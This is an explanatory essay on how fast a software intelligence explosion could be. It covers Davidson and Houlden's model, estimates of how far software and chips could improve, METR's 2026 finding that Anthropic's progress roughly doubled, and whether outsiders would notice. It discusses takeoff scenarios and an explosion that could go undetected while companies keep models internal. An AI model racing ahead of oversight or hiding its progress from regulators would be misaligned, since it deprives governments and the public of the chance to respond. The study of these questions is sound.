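Aschenbrenner's forecast of five OOMs in a year requires both very fast research and five OOMs of improvement left to find. Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate both in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They conclude that a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but is unlikely (about 20%) to fit more than ten. These are years of total progress from software and chips, which they assume have recently contributed equally. Without new chips, three years of total progress therefore takes six years' worth of software improvement.

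The model begins when a company deploys an AI system that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which raises research labour 900-fold. From then on the company gets no more chips, and nobody pauses the work to understand it, make it safe or check whether it is legal.

### What goes into the model

Three main inputs drive the results, and a fourth affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down.

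| Input | Range | Median | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x to 32x | 8x | Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic formula |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | A measured value for computer vision, then five adjustments |
| Distance to the effective limit | 6 to 16 OOMs | 11 OOMs | A comparison with human learning, then mostly guesswork |
| Extra pace from doubling the workforce | 11% to 52% | 23% | Judgement, with no good evidence |

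Three ways of surveying AI researchers put the initial speed-up at 10x, 21x and 28x, while the economic formula put it at 15x. In the formula, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times faster, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. Having them think 30 times faster multiplies the speed by a further 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below all of these estimates, because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

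The estimate of r starts from a measured value of 1.4 in computer vision. Two adjustments raise it to 4 to include gains in capability and post-training, and two more lower it to 1.7 because the stock of chips is fixed. A final adjustment lowers it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse before full automation arrives. The result is close to the original measurement only because large adjustments happen to cancel out.

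### How the simulation runs

The program is a few lines long and assumes that software has recently doubled in quality every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take about 11 days. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden use a shorter time because they include post-training and value a gain in capability more than an equal gain in the number of copies.

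After each doubling, the program multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the workforce doubles. At the median p of 0.3, the next doubling takes 3% less time if r is 1.2, 11% less if r is 2.4, and 15% more if r is 0.6.

The program also lowers r by a fixed amount after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the effective limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 and progress begins to slow after a sixth of the distance, or less than two of the eleven OOMs. If r starts at 3.6, progress keeps accelerating for more than 70% of the way. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction".

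They ran the program many times, drawing the inputs at random from their ranges. The table compares their results with a much simpler calculation, in which software progress gets its initial speed-up and then continues at that pace indefinitely.

| Total AI progress | Time taken | Software speed-up needed | Chance if the initial pace simply continued | Chance in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
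| 3 years or more | One year | 6x | 60% | 57% |
| 3 years or more | Four months | 18x | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | One year | 20x | 17% | 18% |
| 10 years or more | Four months | 60x | 0% | 12% |

The two calculations nearly agree on three years of progress in one year, so that result depends mainly on how much faster research goes when AI first takes over, and much less on whether progress then accelerates. They also agree on ten years in one year, but this is partly a coincidence. In 40% of simulations, the effective limit is less than ten years of progress away, and acceleration in the other simulations offsets this. Acceleration matters most for the four-month results, where it doubles one probability and raises the other from zero.

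Allowing for the time needed to retrain models hardly changes the results. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually, reaching its full effect after five years, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden think this is probably because that version starts from less advanced software, with higher returns and a more distant limit.

Aschenbrenner's five OOMs equal about five years of total progress in these units, so the model's probability for his forecast is between 18% and 57%. Davidson and Houlden very roughly estimate a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the central forecast in *AI 2027*. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a new kind of AI, because that would otherwise take 30 OOMs of software improvement.

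### How far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden base their estimate of the effective limit on human learning. They assume that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, per second. Over 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. If the first AI system able to take over AI research needs 10^28 FLOP of training, human learning is 10,000 times more efficient than that training. This is a gap of four orders of magnitude, but they use a range of two to six because both FLOP totals are uncertain.

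Human learning could itself be far from the limit. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it.

| Possible improvement | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of a given size | 10x to 100,000x |
| Spending more time on relevant material | 3x to 10x |
| Better learning material | 3x to 300x |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3x to 100x |
| Extending the differences that make some people more able | 3x to 10x |
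| Better learning algorithms | 3x to 30x |
| Direct communication between copies | 3x to 10x |

The low estimates multiply to about 4 OOMs and the high ones to 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high to them and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives the final range of 6 to 16 OOMs.

The first item has the clearest calculation behind it. The "Chinchilla" study of language models found that training works best with about 20 tokens of data for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its cells. If each synapse counts as a parameter, the brain should learn from 2 × 10^15 pieces of data, but it gets only about 10^9 in 30 years at one a second. A model with the recommended balance could match the brain using about 4.5 OOMs less computation.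 This estimate treats a synapse as a parameter and a second of experience as a token, and there is little reason to think either comparison is accurate.

Six OOMs would already be more than past research has achieved. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two OOMs in three years, and broader estimates for language models between 2012 and 2023 reach only four or five. However, those figures measure how much less compute was needed to reach the same performance. Davidson and Houlden's limit concerns how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute, where larger gains may be possible.

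Progress could also stop much earlier. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible ceilings. Even the best neural network might use a chip much less efficiently than some other kind of program. Training data might lack the information needed for certain skills, especially those that rely on knowledge people can't put into words. The AI system that starts the process might also have limitations it can't overcome. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels. The comparison with the brain suggests that much more efficient learning is physically possible, but not that an AI company could achieve it with current methods, let alone within a year.

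Ord points out that even an AI with the best possible software would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that favored its opponent, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system.

### More room in chips, but slower progress

Better chips, and more of them, would raise these limits. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues estimate how much each of their three feedback loops could add and how long its delays are now.

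| Feedback loop | Possible gain in effective compute | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 or 13 OOMs | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip design | A further 6 OOMs | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | A further 5 OOMs with energy captured on Earth | Years to build new factories | 80% |

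The software figure comes from a similar comparison with the brain, with five OOMs to reach human learning and about seven beyond it. Chip design could gain about two OOMs with current technology. The rest would require approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. Chip production could grow by nine OOMs beyond the five in the table if solar collectors in space captured all of the sun's energy.

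The physical limit on chips has a firmer basis than the software estimate, but it doesn't show how close engineers could get to it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) examines the limits on all three loops, but it is, by its own description, a rough research note whose methods and conclusions deserve less confidence.

The chip loops are slower but more likely to accelerate. Robots that could build every part of a chip factory, including more robots, would double output each time their number doubled. Any improvement in their design would then make growth accelerate, unless raw materials became much harder to obtain. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of eventual acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design together, and 90% for all three loops. These figures leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

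They think an explosion could develop in several ways. Software might improve rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slow down, leaving a long wait for better chips and new factories. Or software might improve by six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI might shorten the delays in chip-making before progress slowed. If software alone could not sustain acceleration, progress might begin at roughly the pace of 2020–2024 and become very fast only after a large industrial expansion.

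The type of explosion would also affect who controlled it. A software explosion would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms, probably in the United States and perhaps in a single company. Once progress depended on new chips, suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence. A large expansion of chip production would favour countries that can build factories and power plants quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

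Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day or so, about 100 times faster than it has recently. They note that fruit fly populations, and therefore the number of fly brains, can double in days. This is weak evidence that the number of chips could double that fast, because chips are much more flexible than a fly's brain and may take longer to make.

### A million-fold gain

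Six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, is about six years of AI progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden illustrate a gain of that size with estimates from Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* They imagine a company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. After the gain, it has 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person, so each could do ten years' worth of thinking in a month.

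The company now has 1,000 times as many copies, each running four times as fast, so it has 4,000 times as much research labour. That labour has grown from the equivalent of 900,000 people to 3.6 billion, not counting any increase in ability.

Each AI researcher would also be much more capable. Greenblatt measures capability by rank within a profession, and guesses that six OOMs of effective compute would bring the same improvement as moving up eight OOMs in rank. Davidson and Houlden assume that the median technical employee at a leading AI company is about the thousandth best in the world, or three OOMs of rank below the best. On these estimates, the new AI researchers would be ahead of the best human expert by about 2.7 times (8/3) the gap between that expert and the median employee.

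Nobody has measured any part of this conversion. No human ranks above the best one, so the comparison extends a pattern among people to minds unlike any that exist. Greenblatt describes the essay as "more speculative and confusing" than his usual work. A thousandfold gain is easier to compare with experience because it represents about three years of progress, roughly the time it took to go from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, and again from GPT-3.5 to o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. But those systems started well below expert level.

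An enormous research workforce might still take a long time to transform the rest of the world. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI considers it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly after automating its own research, but less clear that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding back radical new technology.

### Efficiency, intelligence and broad ability

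Ord argues that models in which AI labour becomes cheaper and more plentiful describe an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He also thinks these models may underestimate what could happen, because AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

Davidson and Houlden account for greater intelligence by converting it into extra copies. Based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, they assume that doubling training efficiency helps research as much as quadrupling the number of copies. When they count only the gain from copies that need less compute, they get an r of 1 to 2. That range excludes the reductions they make elsewhere to account for a fixed stock of chips, which would bring the whole range below 1. Their case for acceleration therefore relies heavily on how much greater intelligence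 helps.

One objection to counting intelligence this way is that no number of average researchers could do what some exceptional people have done. Davidson answers this by proceeding in small steps. If a slightly more able group of researchers progresses as fast as a less able group three times its size, and this makes research 50% faster, he assumes that the next equal gain in ability will make it another 50% faster, and so on. The equivalent number of researchers soon becomes absurdly large, but the calculation can still be right if each gain in ability helps as much as the last. There is almost no evidence about whether that holds beyond the human range. The gains could even get larger, because the first system to surpass every human might find many ideas that had been too hard for anyone.

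Greater efficiency also might not improve every ability equally. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would let current methods master tasks with no clear way to score the answers. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take skilled humans. A system could have an infinite time horizon on routine computer work and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

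If AI gets rapidly better only at the narrow task of improving algorithms, as in the case Cunningham and colleagues describe, each tenfold gain in efficiency could add less than the last to the abilities that are useful across the economy. AI might then solve long-standing problems in mathematics and help discover new materials, but make slow progress in messier fields.

That gap might not last, because a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn efficiently from experience while in use, which could quickly make its abilities much broader. The steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index with compute is only limited reassurance, because benchmarks favour tasks with answers that are easy to score. Davidson and Houlden's expectation that AI would become far better than people in many broad areas is plausible, but it does not follow from their simulation, which represents AI capability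 as a single number for skill at AI research.

### Guesses inside a formal model

Some readers objected that the equations and random simulations made Davidson and Houlden's guesses look better supported than they were. One asked why better learning algorithms should bring a gain of 3x to 30x rather than 300x or 3,000,000x, and known physical limits hardly constrain the size of that gain.

Davidson agreed that this was an especially weak part of the estimate. It was meant to cover improvements missing from the rest of the list, and came from asking knowledgeable people to guess. He accepted that the true uncertainty was wider than the range in the simulation, but defended using a formal model because it makes the assumptions visible and lets other people change them. The paper calls itself "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and advises readers not to trust the exact numbers.

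Davidson raised the upper estimate for progress beyond human learning from 10 OOMs to 16 to test how much this guess mattered. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%. The chance of the most extreme outcomes therefore depends heavily on an effective limit that nobody knows how to measure.

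The three-year result is less sensitive to that limit, but it depends on an estimate of the initial speed-up, which is based largely on researchers' guesses about a situation none of them has experienced. If AI initially made software progress only four times faster and that pace held, a year would bring two years of total progress. Better measurements of how much AI speeds up research before full automation would therefore test this forecast better than another estimate of the ultimate limits.

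## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

The most direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for most of the difference. The evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the public evidence that AI was the main cause.

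### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, contributing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models, but Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to those models or the company's systems.

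METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from AI companies, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic did give METR free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic also offered one member of the team a job during talks with the company. The team member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

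The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The new pace is about 29 points a year, according to the trend line quoted in dprkay (2026), *dprkay's Shortform*, which implies that the old pace was about 15. METR rounds the result to "around twice" and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

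That caution is sensible, because the result depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the speed-up is an error, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's newest models are close to the maximum score on a growing number of them.

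Estimates of the speed-up have tended to rise with newer models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Anthropic's documents then gave at least 1.5x for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x for a later Haiku model. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from a leading indicator in a private Anthropic report.

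### Whether AI is the cause

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its former level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors helped start it in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind these judgements, so outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate.

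A change in training methods could also explain the speed-up. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested four measures of progress. For each measure, the group fitted eight kinds of curve to data from before a cut-off date, checked how well they predicted later models, then repeated the test with later cut-offs. Three measures had accelerated: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a combined score from mathematics benchmarks. The best predictions for these three came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

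The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, had not accelerated. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their recent training at tasks like that, though a change would also be hard to detect because only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated are all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Several upward-bending curves also predicted them well, so the tests show a speed-up but not its exact rate or whether it is still increasing.

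The acceleration that Epoch AI found began in 2024, before coding agents were good enough to explain it. The blogger nostalgebraist uses this timing to object to METR's conclusion in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models drove the 2024 acceleration, and Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's progress has roughly doubled in speed once. If reasoning training explains OpenAI's doubling, it might also explain Anthropic's, with Anthropic getting the benefit later.

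This is a strong objection, and there isn't enough public data to answer it. Both explanations could be partly right. A new training method could have started Anthropic's speed-up and help from AI could have kept it going, which is close to METR's account. There is also a dispute about how much of the rise is a lasting change of pace. METR rejects the idea that Anthropic's scores only jumped once, but dprkay finds that a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data points quite well.

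METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a bottleneck can be hard to see before it starts to delay work.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. On the most open-ended coding tasks, its success rate rose from 26% to 76% in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. But writing code is a much smaller achievement than doing research independently, and in August AI still did only about a quarter of the company's research and development work with just high-level supervision.

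Claude does best when people have already decided on the goal and how to measure it. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

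In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

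The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in Anthropic's comparison, but this covered only 129 cases, all from moments when the researcher was about to go off course. Successive models have scored higher, which suggests that their judgement is improving, but the comparison does not show that Claude chooses better than researchers do in ordinary work.

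OpenAI published similar figures in September in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, they had worked less than the humans. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at public prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000.

OpenAI also reports that each researcher who runs experiments was running more than ever, though the company also had more chips. People still stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will delay the rest.

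OpenAI released a second set of measurements on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models. An average over all research work therefore hides large differences between kinds of task.

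### Why eight times more code is not eight times more research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what the increase implies.

A researcher also reads, thinks, plans experiments and talks to colleagues. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and begins with a standard formula:

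research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83 times.

That formula assumes that extra code can substitute for other work to a particular degree, but the result hardly depends on the degree chosen. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding and have many more hours for other work, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding far more productive. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

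| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The bigger doubt is that a line of code may be less useful than it used to be. AI may help most with the least important code, which lowers the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7 times on Kwa's assumptions. It may also use more lines than necessary. In a 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same holds at Anthropic, useful code has risen only 4.4-fold and research output has roughly doubled. Researchers also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for following a long-running experiment.

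Kwa estimates that coding agents alone make researchers about 2.5 times faster, but says that others at METR disagree. AI help with other work would raise the figure. But researchers also need chips for experiments, so progress speeds up by less than their output does. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Greenblatt that the pace of research is proportional to researchers' speed to the power 0.55. By that rule, researchers working 2.5 times faster would speed up research by about 1.7 times, and they would have to work 3.5 times faster to double its pace.

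### Working backwards from METR's estimate

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates a much higher figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra starts from the doubling and calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to cause it.

For AI progress to double in speed, software must improve three times as fast as before if software and training compute used to contribute equally and compute growth hasn't sped up. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Software research needs both labour and chips. If they matter equally, labour must be multiplied by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

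Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more help each month to keep the same pace. Cotra therefore estimates that the gain needed today is perhaps tenfold. This would be like giving each researcher ten days of working time in every calendar day, which would help much more than having ten times as many colleagues. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

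Kwa's estimate covers an earlier period and only coding, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but a rise from 2.5 to 10 within months would be remarkable. Either AI now helps a lot with work other than coding, or AI has caused less than a doubling. METR's lower estimate of 1.4x, for models from all developers, fits Kwa's figure much better. If software and compute contributed equally, the 1.4x estimate implies that software improved 1.8 times as fast and that researchers worked about 3.2 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

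### Why people misjudge their own speed

Staff reports of being 12 times faster deserve little weight by themselves. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers did tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Those tools are long out of date, but the gap between perceived and actual speed is still a reason to distrust surveys.

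Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) tried to repeat its earlier trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part before needed 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers needed 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

The estimates are probably too low, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI were often missing. More developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants left out some tasks that they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once could not say how long each task had taken.

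METR concludes that AI had probably made these developers faster by early 2026 than they were a year before, but the trial could not measure by how much. It therefore neither supports nor refutes claims of a fourfold or tenfold gain at AI companies. Heavy users of AI matter most for this question, and they are now the hardest to test.

Researchers therefore rely on surveys, which have their own problems. METR (2026) judged an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and how it divided up its questions. The fourfold gain that Anthropic staff later reported was the median answer in a poll of 130 people, and the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from Redwood Research, argues that such a gain would make Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and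 instead having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely.

People can also overrate the value of work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

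### Longer tasks, unreliable results

Tests of AI systems avoid the problem of self-reports. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

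Long horizons are hard to measure precisely because few test tasks are that long, and the estimates of how long humans take on them are often guesses. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Because of that result, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was much too conservative. But the November figure, which is based on different tasks, is close to that forecast.

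METR also gave models work that depends on judgement. The models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do, however, see improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

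In real work inside AI companies, the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time are still only minutes long. An estimate from benchmark scores puts this length at 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September, but Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's agents also finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. This is consistent with the 12-minute figure if success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so that agents fail at many short tasks and still complete many long ones. Such agents can save a researcher a great deal of time wherever mistakes are easy to spot, but cannot yet run a project alone.

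If AI were greatly speeding up the search for better algorithms everywhere, public records should show it. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which covers the period up to August, found no clear change of pace in any of seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency, including the race to train NanoGPT faster. Mathematical discoveries had sped up somewhat, and discoveries of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in a little over seven months, compared with 6 in all of 2025.

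METR calls this a puzzle, since AI systems have beaten earlier records on several optimisation problems. Companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, or they may use far more computation to look for vulnerabilities. The finding casts some doubt on how widely AI speeds up algorithmic research, but these public contests involve far less money and computing power than Anthropic uses.

### What a doubling implies

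If the pace of progress doubled and then held steady, ten years of progress at the old rate would still take five years, which is far from fitting years of progress into months.

Even a steady speed-up is hard to maintain, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose research effort used to grow threefold each year. To keep software improving at twice its former pace, effort would have to grow ninefold each year, so AI would have to add another factor of three every year. If AI is behind Anthropic's speed-up, a pace that stays at twice the old one would mean AI's help is still growing.

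Cotra points out that this help could compound, since faster progress produces better AI researchers sooner. A naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year holds only if each improvement adds enough to the next for progress to keep compounding without outside help. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires researchers' speed to rise by 15% with each index point. Even a tenfold gain in speed, spread over the 29 points that Anthropic gains in a year, is only about 8% a point.

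METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the doubling. But Anthropic's stock of chips still grew as usual during the period METR studied, so the doubling is only weak evidence of what would happen if that stock were fixed.

The index could provide a better test over the coming year. If a new training method caused most of the speed-up, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about 29 points a year. The same might happen if AI's growing help only offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the rate rose to 50 or 60 points a year without a new training method or faster growth in compute, that would be much stronger evidence that the gains have begun to compound.

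## Whether people outside the companies would notice

Outsiders will need scores for Anthropic's unreleased models to see whether its progress speeds up again over the coming year. METR had such scores only because Anthropic gave METR's staff access. Without such access, observers have to rely on public models, company statements and leaks. Many people therefore worry that an intelligence explosion could be well advanced before the rest of the world knew about it. The earliest versions of this worry were more about speed than secrecy.

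### The claim and its history

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could suddenly get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought this could happen within weeks or even hours, while Hanson expected slower progress spread across many projects.

Bostrom later sorted such scenarios by the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that people might notice nothing unusual during a fast takeoff until it was too late to act.

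AI systems take weeks or months to train, which makes a takeoff within minutes or days seem unlikely. The modern version of the claim allows it to take months. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue that outsiders who watch for new hardware would miss a software intelligence explosion. The company behind it might also stop releasing its best models to keep rivals from learning from them. They write that such an explosion "may not produce any externally visible warning shots". Governments and the public would learn of it late, after the company's staff.

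Stix and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that raises the yearly gain in software efficiency from 3x to 9x, so that a year of progress takes six months. Nineteen months later METR estimated a similar speed-up in the capabilities of Anthropic's models. The public learned of it just a week after METR finished its work at the company, but only because Anthropic had agreed to the study.

### Would the economy change first?

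The best-known reply to the idea of a sudden takeoff is *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), in which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that "weaker AI systems will already have radically transformed the world" before anyone builds very powerful ones. He expected AI that could raise world output by perhaps 50% in a year to arrive years before AI that could double it in a year.

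Christiano made a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling it in four would take growth of 19% a year, which would be hard to miss. History mostly supports his prediction. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found only two likely cases, both before 3000 BC. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

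Economic data would give poor warning of an intelligence explosion because AI research needs so little from the rest of the economy. A company can use a new model on its own software the day it is ready, long before hospitals or builders adopt it. Even $100 billion in extra sales would be less than 0.1% of world output. If AI improved mainly at designing algorithms, the wider economic effect would be even smaller.

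The events of 2026 fit this objection. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, while world output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. That doesn't refute Christiano, because a doubling of the pace at one company could be an early step on the gradual path he expected. He was also right that weaker systems would come first and that people would notice them. But slow economic growth offers little reassurance, because it is compatible both with an explosion that is years away and with one that has begun.

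### What companies keep to themselves

AI companies have often used their best models internally for months before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues. They also cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Companies also have a strong reason to release models, because they need revenue to pay for chips. They have continued to release models often in 2026, contrary to what Stix and colleagues feared. But Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April without making it publicly available, and Safe Superintelligence, another AI company, plans to release nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence.

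Governments sometimes see models before the public does. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed its capabilities. OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July. Officials had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. The companies meant to sell all three models. Officials might never learn of a model that a company used only for its own research.

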